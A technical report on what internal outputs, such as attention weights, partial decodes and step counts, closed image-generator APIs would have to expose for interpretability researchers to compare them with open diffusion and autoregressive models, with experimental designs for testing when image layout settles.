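# What an access interface to closed image generators would have to expose for interpretability comparisons

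## How the two kinds of image generator work and what closed ones return today

An AI image generator produces a picture from a written description, the *prompt*. Interpretability researchers study how a generator does this by examining the numbers the model computes along the way. They try to work out, for example, which parts of the picture depend on which words, or how early the layout settles. For that they need the model's *weights* (the numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted), or at least a way to see some of what the model computes. Most of this work has therefore used open models such as Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download.

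Many of the generators in daily use are closed. The company runs the model on its own servers, and customers reach it through an *API*, an interface through which one program sends requests to another and gets replies. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), which announces its newest image models, reports usage of 4 billion images a week. It is mostly unknown whether findings from open models hold for systems like these, because the test needs internal values and the API returns pictures. A second obstacle is that most findings come from open *diffusion models*, while OpenAI has described at least one of its generators as *autoregressive*, meaning it makes pictures in a quite different way.

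This report therefore covers which further outputs would let an outsider test, on a closed generator, a finding from an open diffusion model, and what risks exposing those outputs would create. An internal output can reveal how the company built the model or what it trained on, which is a commercial risk. It can also create a safety risk by helping people get around the model's safeguards.

### Diffusion: cleaning up noise

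A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, guided by the prompt. Most of the well-studied ones are *latent* diffusion models, which work on a compressed version of the picture (the *latent*) instead of on pixels. In the first Stable Diffusion models, a 512-by-512-pixel image, which is 786,432 numbers, corresponds to a latent of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each, or 16,384 numbers. Generation then goes like this:

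1. A *prompt encoder*, which is a language network, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or word fragment.
2. The program fills a latent with random numbers. A *seed* determines which ones, so the same seed and prompt give the same picture again.
3. A large network, the *denoiser*, takes in the noisy latent, the current step and the prompt vectors, and predicts the noise. The program removes part of the predicted noise and runs the denoiser again on the slightly cleaner latent, typically for a few dozen steps.
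4. An *image decoder* expands the final latent into pixels.

The training procedure explains why step 3 works. Engineers take the latent z₀ of a real picture and mix it with random noise ε:

zₜ = aₜ·z₀ + bₜ·ε

Here t is the noise level; as it rises, aₜ shrinks and bₜ grows. The denoiser receives zₜ, t and the picture's caption, and training adjusts its weights until its prediction ε̂ comes close to the true ε. Now rearrange the formula:

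ẑ₀ = (zₜ − bₜ·ε̂) / aₜ

This is an estimate of the *finished* picture, and it exists at every step, including early ones where the latent itself looks like static. Anyone with the image decoder can turn it into pixels. (Some newer models predict a quantity other than the noise, but the same kind of rearrangement works for them.) Early estimates tend to show blurry masses of color, and detail comes later. Each estimate covers the whole picture, and any region can still change until the last step.

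### Autoregression: one piece after another

An autoregressive image generator produces an image as a sequence of pieces, predicting each one from the prompt and the pieces before it, as chatbots do with text. Images, unlike text, don't already come as sequences, so engineers first train a *tokenizer* to convert images into sequences and back.

The tokenizer's encoder computes one vector for each small patch of a picture. It replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the *codebook*, and the entry's number is the *image token* for that patch. In LlamaGen, an open autoregressive generator from 2024, the codebook has 16,384 entries, and a 256-by-256-pixel image becomes a 16-by-16 grid of tokens, or 256 whole numbers. The tokenizer's decoder turns a grid of tokens back into pixels.

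To generate, the network reads the prompt and computes a raw score for each of the 16,384 codebook entries. These scores are the *logits*. A standard function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, so that logits of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the network again for the next token. It goes along the top row from left to right, then the second row, and so on, 256 times over. In symbols, with c for the prompt and xᵢ for the i-th token:

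p(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | x₁, c) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

Halfway through, a row-by-row generator has produced the final tokens for the top half of the picture and none for the bottom half. This makes it hard to apply findings about diffusion models to row-by-row generators. For example, the layout of a whole picture can settle in the first fifth of a diffusion model's steps, but a row-by-row generator has produced only the top fifth of the picture by that point.

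Two variants matter later, because each one removes something that the plain version has.

A *next-scale generator* predicts a coarse token grid for the whole image, then successively finer ones. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (Tian et al., 2024) introduced the approach. For a 256-by-256-pixel image, its model starts with a single token for the entire picture, then predicts a 2-by-2 grid, and reaches 16 by 16 at the tenth grid, for 680 tokens in total. It predicts all the tokens in a grid at once, and each grid adds detail to the sum of the earlier ones. A half-finished image is therefore a complete but coarse picture, much closer to a half-finished diffusion image than the strip of sky was.

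A *diffusion head* removes the need for a codebook. The large network still works through the image piece by piece, but at each position it outputs a vector instead of 16,384 scores. A small diffusion model then uses that vector to turn random noise into the content of the patch. *Autoregressive Image Generation without Vector Quantization* (Li et al., 2024) showed that this works well. Such a generator is autoregressive but has no image-token logits for its provider to expose, so researchers need to ask providers for more detail than whether a generator is diffusion or autoregressive.

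### Inside the network

Most recent generators of both kinds use a *transformer* as the large network. (The first Stable Diffusion models used an older design, the U-Net, with attention layers built in.) A transformer handles its input as a row of positions. One position might hold a prompt word, and another might hold a patch of the image.

Each position carries a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers, the *residual stream*. The network consists of a stack of *layers*, often several dozen, and every layer reads the vectors, computes something, and *adds* the result:

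h ← h + attention(h), then h ← h + MLP(h)

The MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so what an early layer adds can remain there for a much later layer to use. This makes the stream convenient for researchers to examine. In an autoregressive generator with a codebook, a last step converts the final vector at a position into the logits for the next token.

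Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several *attention heads* that work in parallel. For a given position, a head computes how well every available position matches it, turns the matches into shares that add up to one, called *attention weights*, and takes in information from each position in proportion to its weight. If a patch in the lower left of a picture gives 0.6 of its weight to the word "dog" in some head, that suggests, but does not establish, that the head brings in information about the dog there. In the older diffusion designs, image positions take in information from the prompt through separate attention layers. In many newer models, prompt and image positions form one sequence and share the same attention.

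*Activation* is the general term for a numerical value inside a model at a given layer, position and step. A hypothetical diffusion transformer with 40 layers, 4,096 image positions and 2,000 numbers per vector would produce about 330 million residual-stream values in one pass through the network, and more than 16 billion over the 50 steps used to generate one image. No interface will return that much data by default, even if the provider has no concerns about secrecy.

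One more procedure complicates every internal output. It goes by the name of *guidance*, and generators of both kinds use it to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = without prompt + w · (with prompt − without prompt)

For a diffusion model the predictions are noise estimates, and for an autoregressive model with a codebook they are logits. Suppose a token scores 2 with the prompt and 1 without it. With w = 3, its guided score is 1 + 3 · (2 − 1) = 4, so the prompt's effect has tripled. "The logits at position 40" could therefore mean the logits from the run with the prompt, those from the run without it, or the guided logits, and "the activations" could come from either run. Nobody can compare the values a provider returns unless the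 provider specifies which of these they are. Some companies train a faster model that imitates the guided result in a single run, and such a model has only one set of logits and one set of activations.

### Structured access

Releasing the weights would settle all of this, but companies with closed models have decided against it. The alternative with the most literature behind it is *structured access*, which lets outsiders use or study a model through a controlled interface without receiving its weights. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) set out the idea, arguing that developers could offer safe uses of a model while keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading if they kept it on their own servers and let users interact with it only remotely. Shevlane's approach requires developers to restrict what people do with the model and to stop them from undoing those restrictions by modifying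 or reverse engineering it.

That last clause is a problem for interpretability, which is a kind of reverse engineering. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what access different kinds of outside research need, found that ordinary commercial APIs often provide too little, and proposed dedicated research APIs. They covered frontier models in general, mainly language models. Someone still has to go through the candidate outputs for image generators one at a time, starting with what the companies already return.

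### What OpenAI and Google return

The table gives the position in the two companies' own documentation, as of autumn 2026.

| Output | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Final image | Yes | Yes, with a SynthID watermark |
| Rewritten prompt | Through the Responses API only | None described |
| Previews or drafts | Up to three partial images, on request | Up to two interim images (Gemini 3 image models) |
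| Text about the process | None | "Thoughts", on request |
| Token counts | Input and output, split into text and image | Bills for tokens, including thinking tokens |
| Attention weights, image-token scores, activations | No field for any of them | None described |

The evidence for the last row is stronger for OpenAI than for Google. OpenAI's *Images* is a reference page that lists the fields of a reply, so a field's absence from the page is evidence that the API doesn't return it. The August 2026 version of Google's *Nano Banana image generation* is a developer guide, which may not cover everything the API returns. The October version lists a newer model, Nano Banana 2.1, first, and its basic examples retrieve only the final image.

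To find out which words an image region depends on, a researcher must first know which words the generator received, and these can differ from what the user wrote. OpenAI offers two routes to the same image models. In the Responses API, a general language model receives the request and calls the image model as a tool. According to the September 2026 version of OpenAI's *Image generation*, that language model automatically revises the prompt, and the reply includes the revision. In the Image API, the customer calls the image model directly, and the reply includes no revised prompt for current models. It is unclear whether any rewriting happens on this second route. OpenAI's *Create image*, which documents the settings of a request, mentions a `prompt_rewriter` option in a note on vector graphics but doesn't explain it.

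Neither company labels its drafts with the point in the process at which they were produced, and that information is important for comparing them with diffusion steps. OpenAI warns that customers may receive fewer partial images than they requested if the final image is ready sooner.

Some closed generators also plan an image before rendering it, but outsiders see little of the plan. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Image generation* describes a `complexity` setting for the GPT-Image-2.6 models, which controls how much planning the model does first. The reply has no field for the plan. Google discloses more, since customers can request the text of the model's "thoughts" along with the interim images. Google also attaches *thought signatures* to its replies, which it describes as encrypted representations of the model's internal thought process. Only Google can read these signatures,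 but customers send them back with the next request so that the model can continue where it left off.

The settings a customer can control are as limited as the outputs. OpenAI documents settings such as size, quality, file format and moderation strictness, but none for the seed, the number of steps or the strength of guidance. An outsider can't repeat a run exactly, so they can't change one word of the prompt while keeping everything else the same.

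Even a token count can give something away, however. For its models before GPT Image 2, which OpenAI describes as first producing "specialized image tokens", the company publishes the number of tokens per picture. A square image takes 272 at low quality, 1,056 at medium and 4,160 at high. Those numbers are 16 × 17, 32 × 33 and 64 × 65. And a portrait image costs slightly more than a landscape image with exactly as many pixels, 408 tokens against 400 at low quality, which looks odd until one supposes a grid with one extra token per row: 24 rows of 17 make 408, and 16 rows of 25 make 400. The same rule reproduces all nine figures that OpenAI gives. OpenAI doesn't describe any such grid, so this is a guess from arithmetic, and it leaves open whether a codebook was involved or in what order the tokens came. It's still a lot to learn about a closed model from a billing table. (The trick probably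 doesn't carry over to newer models, since OpenAI notes that a larger image can now take fewer tokens than a smaller one.)

OpenAI also deliberately returns some internal information in *reduced form*, as a summary that keeps what the recipient needs and omits detail that would reveal too much. When its filters block a request, the error can include the stage where the block happened and a broad category such as "harassment" or "violence". OpenAI says this gives developers some context for debugging without exposing the filter's internal labels or scores. A provider could do the same with a generator's internals, for instance by returning attention weights averaged over all heads, or the five most likely image tokens at a position instead of all 16,384 scores.

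## Setting up the comparison: models, prompts and facts the provider must state

Suppose a researcher sends the prompt "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere" (the example prompt from here on) to a provider that returns attention weights. The reply includes a map, labeled "step 20 of 40", of how strongly each part of the picture draws on the word "red". If the generator is a diffusion model, the map probably covers the whole picture with its noise partly removed. If the generator produces the picture row by row, half of it may not exist yet. And if a language model first rewrote the prompt as "a glossy crimson cube beside a navy ball", the generator never received the word "red", and it's unclear what the map shows.

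### Five facts to state with every internal output

To make internal outputs usable, a provider would have to state at least the following:

1. What the generator predicts, and what turns the prediction into pixels. It may choose tokens from a codebook, compute vectors for a diffusion head, or denoise a whole latent.
2. The order in which the image comes into being: everywhere at once, row by row, or from coarse to fine.
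3. The exact text that the generator received.
4. The strength of the guidance, and which of its two runs, or their combination, the returned values come from.
5. What counts as a step, and how many there are.

The third fact matters more as the products get more elaborate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and reason about a basic prompt while producing the final image. (A *system card* is a developer's description of a model's risks and safety tests.) In this mode, the text that reaches the image model may share few words with what the user typed.

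The fifth fact can also be confusing, because a generator with a diffusion head has two kinds of step. If it produces 256 patches and runs 50 denoising steps on each, "step 128" could mean that half the patches are done or that the generator is on the third patch.

The provider should give the exact model version. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, so a researcher can't tell from the product name which model produced a picture.

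### What OpenAI has said about its architecture

OpenAI was fairly open about this in 2025. Its addendum to the system card for GPT-4o, which then generated ChatGPT's images, described the generator as "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT" and contrasted it with DALL·E, OpenAI's earlier diffusion model (OpenAI, 2025). That description doesn't specify which autoregressive design it used.

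OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) also contains a hint about the model's architecture. It opens with a generated photo of a woman writing on a whiteboard, and the prompt for the photo specifies the writing. Part of it reads "tokens -> [transformer] -> [diffusion] -> pixels", and another line suggests combining an autoregressive model with "a powerful decoder". It seems unlikely that OpenAI made this up, but it is text in a demo prompt, and OpenAI didn't present it as a description of the product.

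OpenAI became less forthcoming in 2026. When it launched Images 2.0 in April, it declined to tell reporters what kind of model it used, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*. Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* adds that OpenAI's research lead, Boyuan Chen, called the architecture "revamped from scratch" but wouldn't say whether it used diffusion or autoregression. The system card for Images 2.5 describes the training data in general terms and the safety measures in detail, but doesn't mention architecture, image order, guidance or steps.

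Some of those facts may well have changed between versions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026) reports that generation takes up to 50 percent less time than with Images 2.0. The speed-up could come from fewer steps, a model that imitates the guided result in a single run, or better hardware. Only the first two would change how a researcher should interpret the internal outputs.

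Token counts don't supply the missing information either. The developer Simon Willison generated a 3840-by-2160-pixel picture with gpt-image-2, the API version of Images 2.0, and OpenAI billed it as 13,342 output tokens. The billing figures for OpenAI's older models fitted a grid with one extra token per row, but 13,342 is 2 × 7 × 953, so it doesn't fit any such grid of roughly the picture's shape. The total may include other kinds of token, or a token may now be a billing unit that no longer corresponds to a patch.

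### Guessing the architecture from the pictures

If the provider doesn't state the architecture, outsiders can try to infer it from finished images. The most direct attempt for GPT-4o is in the benchmark report *GPT-ImgEval* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, April 2025). GPT-4o's image generation had no API yet, so the researchers wrote scripts that submitted prompts through the ChatGPT website and collected the images.

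They considered two designs. One was a next-scale generator, which would fit the animation that ChatGPT displayed while users waited, in which a blurry picture gradually sharpened. The other was an autoregressive transformer followed by a diffusion model that produces the final image, which would fit the whiteboard. To choose between them, they:

1. generated 10,000 images with a next-scale generator and 10,000 with a diffusion-based head, using identical prompts from GenEval (a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain the right objects, numbers, colors and positions);
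2. trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart;
3. ran the classifier on images from GPT-4o.

The classifier consistently labeled GPT-4o's images as diffusion-based. The paper calls this "strong empirical evidence" for a diffusion head, though it gives no percentage.

I̶t̶ is weaker evidence than that.

A classifier with two possible answers has to give one of them, even for an image from a third kind of generator. In a made-up example, a researcher starts out thinking that three designs are equally likely: a diffusion decoder, a next-scale generator, and something else. The chance of a "diffusion" verdict is 95 percent for the first design, 5 percent for the second, and 80 percent for the third, because its images happen to have a similar texture to the first's. After a "diffusion" verdict, the probabilities of the three designs are about 53, 3 and 44 percent. The result nearly rules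 out the next-scale generator but gives very little evidence for choosing between the other two.

The classifier may also have reacted to texture left by enlargement. Yan and colleagues themselves suspect that GPT-4o enlarges and sharpens its images in a final stage, since it returned sharp pictures even when they asked for blurry ones. A better test would train the classifier on several generators of each kind, put every image through the same enlargement, include a "neither" option, and check the classifier on generators it hadn't seen in training.

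Even a correct "diffusion" label wouldn't settle whether GPT-4o uses a codebook. A diffusion model could generate an image patch by patch from the transformer's vectors, with no codebook, or it could render a finished grid of codebook tokens. The paper argues that GPT-4o probably doesn't use a codebook, partly because it fails to copy an image exactly when told to change nothing, while tokenizers with codebooks reproduce images well.

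*VTBench* (Lin, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well tokenizers reproduce images, and its results undercut this argument. It scored each copy by how closely its pixels matched the original, in decibels, where higher is better. On 1024-by-1024-pixel images, LlamaGen's codebook tokenizer scored about 29, while the continuous encoders of two diffusion models, which use no codebook, scored 38 and 41. GPT-4o, asked to recreate each image exactly, scored 15. Yet when GPT-4o copied movie posters, the error rate for the lettering was only about 2 percent. GPT-4o seems to redraw the picture with the right content but slightly different pixels, and if so, its low score tells us little about its tokenizer.

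In the first version of their paper, Lin and colleagues guessed the opposite about the architecture, judging a next-scale tokenizer more likely than a diffusion-based encoder and decoder. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities*, wrote that there was no definitive evidence and declined to speculate.

I think the third paper is right. But all three papers concern a generator that OpenAI has since replaced, and their guesses may not apply to the 2026 architecture at all if it really is new.

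### Why the comparison needs three models

The obvious experiment takes a finding from an open diffusion model and tests it on the closed generator. Suppose the finding fails there. The cause could be that the closed model is autoregressive, or it could be something particular to that model, such as its training data, its size or its prompt encoder. In symbols, let f stand for the effect of the generator family and q for the quirks of a single model:

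closed − open diffusion = (f_closed − f_diffusion) + (q_closed − q_diffusion)

One measured difference can't separate the two brackets.

GenEval scores show how large the quirks can be. One of its tasks asks for an object in a stated position relative to another, much like the cube and the sphere. Yan and colleagues list scores on this task of 0.04 out of 1 for the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.79 for the autoregressive Janus-Pro. These two scores alone would suggest that autoregressive models are much better at positions, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, also a diffusion model, scores 0.34, well above the autoregressive LlamaGen's 0.07. These scores are for finished pictures, but there's no obvious reason for internal values to vary less.

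Adding an open autoregressive model helps. If the closed model is autoregressive too, the family effect cancels out of the difference between those two models, and only quirks remain. Given a finding that holds in the open diffusion model, there are four possible results:

| Open autoregressive model | Closed model | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The finding doesn't depend on the generator family |
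| Fails | Fails | The finding may be specific to diffusion models |
| Holds | Fails | Something particular to the closed model |
| Fails | Holds | A quirk of the open autoregressive model, or a diffusion stage in the closed one |

A two-model comparison can't distinguish the second row from the third. The readings assume that the closed model is autoregressive, which is unknown for OpenAI's current models, so the design depends on the provider stating the first two facts on the list. Three models are a bare minimum. The open diffusion model has its own quirks, and a second open model from each family would show how much models of the same kind differ.

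The open models also need to be able to draw the example, which makes LlamaGen a poor candidate. Janus-Pro, which has a codebook, is a better one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scores 0.34, so a researcher who wants 20 correct pictures should expect to generate about 60. If the closed model has a diffusion head, the open autoregressive model should have one too, which could be hard to arrange. Yan and colleagues list one such model, Orthus, whose better version scores 0.27 on a test of world knowledge, compared with 0.80 for GPT-4o. With a gap that wide, a difference in internal values might only reflect a difference in ability.

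### Prompts, seeds and a shuffled control

A researcher can conclude little from a single picture of a red cube, because another seed might give a different result. The researcher runs each prompt with perhaps 20 seeds and records how much the internal values vary when only the seed changes. An effect of the prompt has to be distinguishable from that variation.

To find the effect of one word, the researcher also runs a matched prompt, "a green cube to the left of a blue sphere". Ideally only the cube's color changes, and any difference in the internal values comes from the word. (Changing "left" to "right" would move both objects, so almost every region would differ.)

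Using the same seeds for both prompts makes the comparison much more precise. If the measured value has variance σ² across seeds, and the values for the two prompts have correlation ρ when they share a seed, then the average difference over n pairs has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

Without shared seeds, the correlation ρ between measurements on paired pictures is zero. If shared seeds raise it to 0.8, the researcher needs a fifth as many pictures for the same precision. Diffusion models benefit most, since the starting noise strongly influences the layout. In an autoregressive generator, the seed fixes the random draws, but once the two prompts lead to different tokens, all later predictions depend on those differences, and the pictures can diverge. OpenAI documents no seed setting, so on its models a researcher would have to compare averages over many unpaired pictures.

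The remaining control, the *shuffled-prompt control*, tests whether the overlap depends on the prompt. The attention map for "cube" might overlap well with the cube only because objects and attention both tend to be near the middle of the picture. To check this, the researcher matches each picture with the map from a randomly chosen other prompt and recomputes the overlap. If 4 out of 999 such shuffles produce at least as much overlap as the true matching, the chance of getting this much overlap without a real connection is about (4 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.5 percent.

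This requires a set of similar prompts to shuffle. Four colors, three shapes and two sides, with no color or shape repeated within a prompt, give 144 versions of the example. With 20 seeds each, every model must generate 2,880 pictures. Willison's large picture cost about 40 cents, so the closed model's pictures would cost around $1,150 at that price, and smaller ones should cost less. Shuffling the prompts requires no new pictures.

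### Three findings to test

Three findings from open diffusion models make good test cases, and each requires different outputs from the provider.

The first is that words map to regions. In the example, patches showing the cube should attend more to "red" and "cube" than patches showing the sphere do. Testing this requires the attention weights and the exact prompt the generator received.

The second is that layout settles early, with the cube's place on the left fixed well before its edges and surface. A researcher can check this with images decoded from unfinished states, if they come with step numbers. For a row-by-row generator, the closest equivalent is to check whether the model's internal state determines the sphere's position before the generator reaches the sphere's rows.

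Third, researchers can steer named features. They identify a pattern of activations that seems to stand for "red", strengthen it while the model processes the prompt for a green cube and a blue sphere, and check whether the cube turns red and the sphere stays blue. This requires the provider to let outsiders both read and change the model's activations.

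## Partly finished images at fixed steps

To test whether a closed generator settles layout early, a researcher needs *partial decodes*, which are images made from the generator's unfinished state at specified points in the process. They are the only internal output that anyone can inspect by eye, but they're easy to misread because the same blurry cube means different things in different generators.

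### What a half-finished picture contains

In a diffusion model, the partial decode is the current estimate of the clean picture, ẑ₀ = (zₜ − bₜ·ε̂) / aₜ, turned into pixels.

People often decode the noisy latent zₜ instead. According to *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023), this tends to show a fully formed picture emerging from static, which hides most of the changes along the way. In one of the paper's portraits, rough facial features and colors appear, and a blob above the face later turns into a hat.

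Early estimates are blurry because training penalizes the squared error of the predicted noise, and the prediction with the smallest expected error corresponds to an average over all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy image. If the cube could still end up anywhere in the left half, the estimate shows a reddish smear there. Errors in ε̂ also affect early estimates more, because they are multiplied by bₜ/aₜ. With the common choice aₜ² + bₜ² = 1, that factor is about 10 when aₜ is 0.1 and about 0.5 when aₜ is 0.9.

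In a row-by-row generator, the partial decode contains only the rows produced so far, so the provider has to crop the rest of the image or fill it with gray.

A next-scale generator is different again. The program looks up each token's vector in the codebook, enlarges every grid to full size, and adds up the grids it has so far:

fₖ = enlarge(r₁) + enlarge(r₂) + … + enlarge(rₖ)

Here r₁ to rₖ are the grids of looked-up vectors, from coarsest to finest. Decoding fₖ gives the partial decode, and decoding the same sum after the last grid gives the finished picture, as *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) explains. Later grids can change how any region looks, but the generator never replaces a token it has already chosen.

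In a diffusion model's estimate of a red cube, a reddish smear may mean that the cube's position can still change. In a next-scale generator, the same smear may mean that the position is final and only the edges are missing. If a row-by-row generator shows no cube, it may not have reached the cube's rows yet.

The halfway point of generation depends on whether one counts steps, tokens or noise removed. The next-scale model by Tian and colleagues predicts ten token grids, one per step, and after five steps it has produced only 55 of its 680 tokens, or 8 percent. In diffusion models, the steps often aren't evenly spaced in noise level, so half the noise isn't necessarily gone after step 20 of 40.

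In some designs, an autoregressive model first fixes the content and a diffusion model then renders the whole picture. If the provider decodes only the rendering stage, the pictures go from blurry to sharp as in an ordinary diffusion model, even though the layout was fixed before the first one. The blurry-to-sharp animation that ChatGPT showed with GPT-4o would also fit this design. A provider would have to state which stage its partial decodes come from.

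### Visible and settled are different things

The obvious way to score a partial decode is to run an object detector on it, a program that finds objects in a picture and gives a confidence for each. This tells a researcher when the cube becomes *visible*. (Detectors mostly learn from sharp photos, so the researcher should also blur some finished pictures to the same degree and check that the detector still finds the cube in those.)

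But a property can be settled before it is visible. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) shows several faces generated from the same intermediate latent. The faces shared attributes even when the latent came from an early step, where those attributes were imperceptible. A shape can also be visible long before its identity is settled, like the blob in the portrait that later became a hat.

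To find out when a property is settled, a researcher can restart the generator:

1. Run the generator to a stated point and save its state.
2. Continue from that state several times, with new random numbers each time.
3. Run the detector on the finished pictures and record whether there is a cube, where it is, and what color it has.
4. Compare how much these pictures differ with how much pictures from entirely fresh runs differ.

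Step 4 is needed because the prompt already settles a lot. It puts the cube on the left, so most fresh runs will put it there too, and agreement among the continuations proves little by itself. A simple measure that takes this into account is

settled share = 1 − (average variance among continuations of the same state) / (variance among fresh runs)

The measure is 0 if the saved state adds nothing to the prompt, and 1 if all continuations agree. For a yes-or-no property that holds in a share p of the pictures, the variance is p(1 − p). If the fresh runs all agree, the prompt alone determines the property, leaving nothing to measure.

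Researchers have already used restarts like this on diffusion models. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) samples final images by resuming the process from the latent at a given step. *Critical windows* (2024) starts from the observation that particular features of an image are determined in narrow intervals of the process, and attempts to prove mathematically that such intervals exist.

Li, Karan and Chen (2025) extended the theory to autoregressive models in *Blink of an eye*. For a diffusion model, they add noise to a picture of a cat, generate again from there, and check whether the result is still a cat. For a language model, they cut off the end of a story about a cat and let the model write a new ending. The formal version compares a small set of outputs with a larger set that contains it, such as pictures of red cubes within pictures of cubes. If the regenerated pictures all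 show cubes, in the usual mix of colors, then the object was settled at that point but the color wasn't.

This allows the same test to be run on both families, but the expected results may differ because the theory allows features to settle in a different order in different kinds of generator, even when both learned from the same data. The paper's experiments are on language models solving math and reasoning problems, so they don't show what happens in an autoregressive image generator.

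The restarts in step 2 need new random draws. These are easy to get from an autoregressive generator, which draws random numbers for every token, but some diffusion samplers use randomness only for the starting noise. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) notes that this is true of DDIM. Ten restarts with DDIM therefore produce the same picture ten times, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that everything is settled at step one. The provider has to switch to a sampler that adds fresh noise, or take the finished picture, add noise back to the chosen level and generate again. It also has to report how much noise it adds, because more noise makes everything look less settled.

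### The cube with made-up numbers

Suppose a researcher generates the example prompt 100 times with an open diffusion model, saves each run at three points, and continues each saved state twice. Two continuations are enough, since half the squared difference between them equals the variance on average. That makes 600 pictures. Among fresh runs, 80 percent of the pictures contain a cube, the cube's center varies with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the picture's width, and 10 percent of the cubes aren't red. The results might look like this:

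| Steps done | Detector's confidence in a cube | Presence settled | Position settled | Color settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 50% | 75% | 20% |
| 25% | 0.40 | 90% | 96% | 70% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 99% | over 99% | 95% |

The 75 percent in the first row means the cube's center varies by only 5 percent of the width among continuations, because 1 − 5²/10² = 0.75. At that point the detector finds almost nothing in the partial decode. A researcher who had only the partial decodes would conclude that the cube's position was determined much later than it was.

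Now take a row-by-row generator with 16 rows of tokens, in which the cube and the sphere both occupy rows 7 to 12. After six rows, 38 percent of the way through, the partial decode shows only background. If the position is about 0 percent settled there and jumps to 90 percent within the next row or two, the generator settles objects as it draws them. If it's already 60 percent settled, something earlier restricts where the cube can go, perhaps the edge of a table in row 6. In a standard transformer, the prompt and the tokens so far are all that a continuation depends on, so the restriction has to come from them. (It could still be hard to see in the pixels, which is a reason to look at activations.)

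Researchers can compare the order in which properties settle in the two models, even though the models' percentages of steps aren't comparable. In the table, color is 70 percent settled when position is 96 percent settled. A researcher can check how settled color is in the closed generator when position reaches 96 percent there, however the provider counts steps.

### When composition settles in open models

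The most detailed evidence on diffusion comes from Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*. They used the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.4, run over 50 steps, to predict which region each object in the prompt would occupy in the final picture. They scored each prediction by dividing the area shared by the predicted and actual regions by the area they cover together.

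At the first step, the overlap score was already about 0.26. Two regions of equal size with that score share about 41 percent of their area, so the layout was only rough. The estimate of the clean picture did not show this layout yet. The score had leveled off by the middle of the process.

Tinaz and colleagues also tried to force a bee, a book or a dog into a chosen quarter of the picture by changing activations. This worked in the first 40 percent of the process. Between 40 and 80 percent, objects no longer moved. One attempt turned a teacup in the target quarter into a book and left the original book where it was. Style changes, such as a cartoon look, failed early but worked in this middle period. In the last 20 percent, only fine texture still changed.

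These results are good evidence that layout comes before style in this model, but they don't show exactly when the layout settles. The overlap scores cover only the first step, the middle and the end, so the layout could have settled at step 5 or at step 24. A failed attempt to move an object might mean that the intervention was too weak rather than that the layout had settled, since even the early attempts needed a strong one. Restarting generation from partly finished images would narrow down the timing without requiring any attempt to move objects.

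Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, found a compatible pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 60 prompts with 16 seeds each. The maps of which image regions draw on which words change most in the early steps and only slightly in the late ones. Xiao and Legrady don't claim that this holds for newer transformer-based diffusion models or for other samplers. Tinaz and colleagues expect similar results from other diffusion architectures, but they tested only one.

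For next-scale generators, *Inference-Time Scaling for Visual AutoRegressive modeling by Searching Representative Samples* (2026) has the closest experiment to a restart test. The experiment replaces the random numbers at one of ten grids, numbered 0 to 9, to see how the final picture changes. Replacing them at grid 1 changes the picture a lot. At grid 2 the change is noticeably smaller, and from then on it is mainly in texture, edges and local detail. If the grids have the same sizes as in Tian and colleagues' model, the first 5 of 680 tokens largely fix the spatial structure.

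*Kingfisher* (2026) similarly reports that in Infinity, an open next-scale generator, the first few grids of a real image are nearly enough to recover its content. These grids also have the most influence on the identity, shape and color of objects, and the paper describes them as entangled with background, lighting and style. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) also attributes layout and viewpoint to the early grids.

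The two families may differ here. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, style could still change after the layout was final, while in Infinity style and layout seem to settle together. These results don't clearly contradict each other, because Tinaz and colleagues changed the look of whole pictures, for example to a cartoon style, rather than the color of one cube. Restarting both models on the cube prompt would show whether "red" settles later than "left" in Stable Diffusion but at the same time in Infinity.

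*FasterVAR* (2025) slightly complicates this. It scores the intermediate results of next-scale models with CLIP and DINO, two networks that compare images by content, and finds that the content scores level off before the structure has finished developing. But these scores measure what is visible, so they rise when a cube gets sharp enough for the network to recognize, even if its position was final several grids earlier.

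None of these studies covers row-by-row generators, where the restart test would be easiest to run.

### Why previews and drafts don't do the job

OpenAI's streaming previews look like partial decodes, but each comes with only an index number, which gives its order among the previews, not its step. A preview with index 1 could come from 20 percent or 80 percent of the way through generation. The price doesn't reveal the step either, since OpenAI charges the same 100 image output tokens, about 0.3 cents, for every preview. Images that generate quickly may also arrive with fewer previews than requested, so an experiment could have systematically less data for easy prompts than for hard ones.

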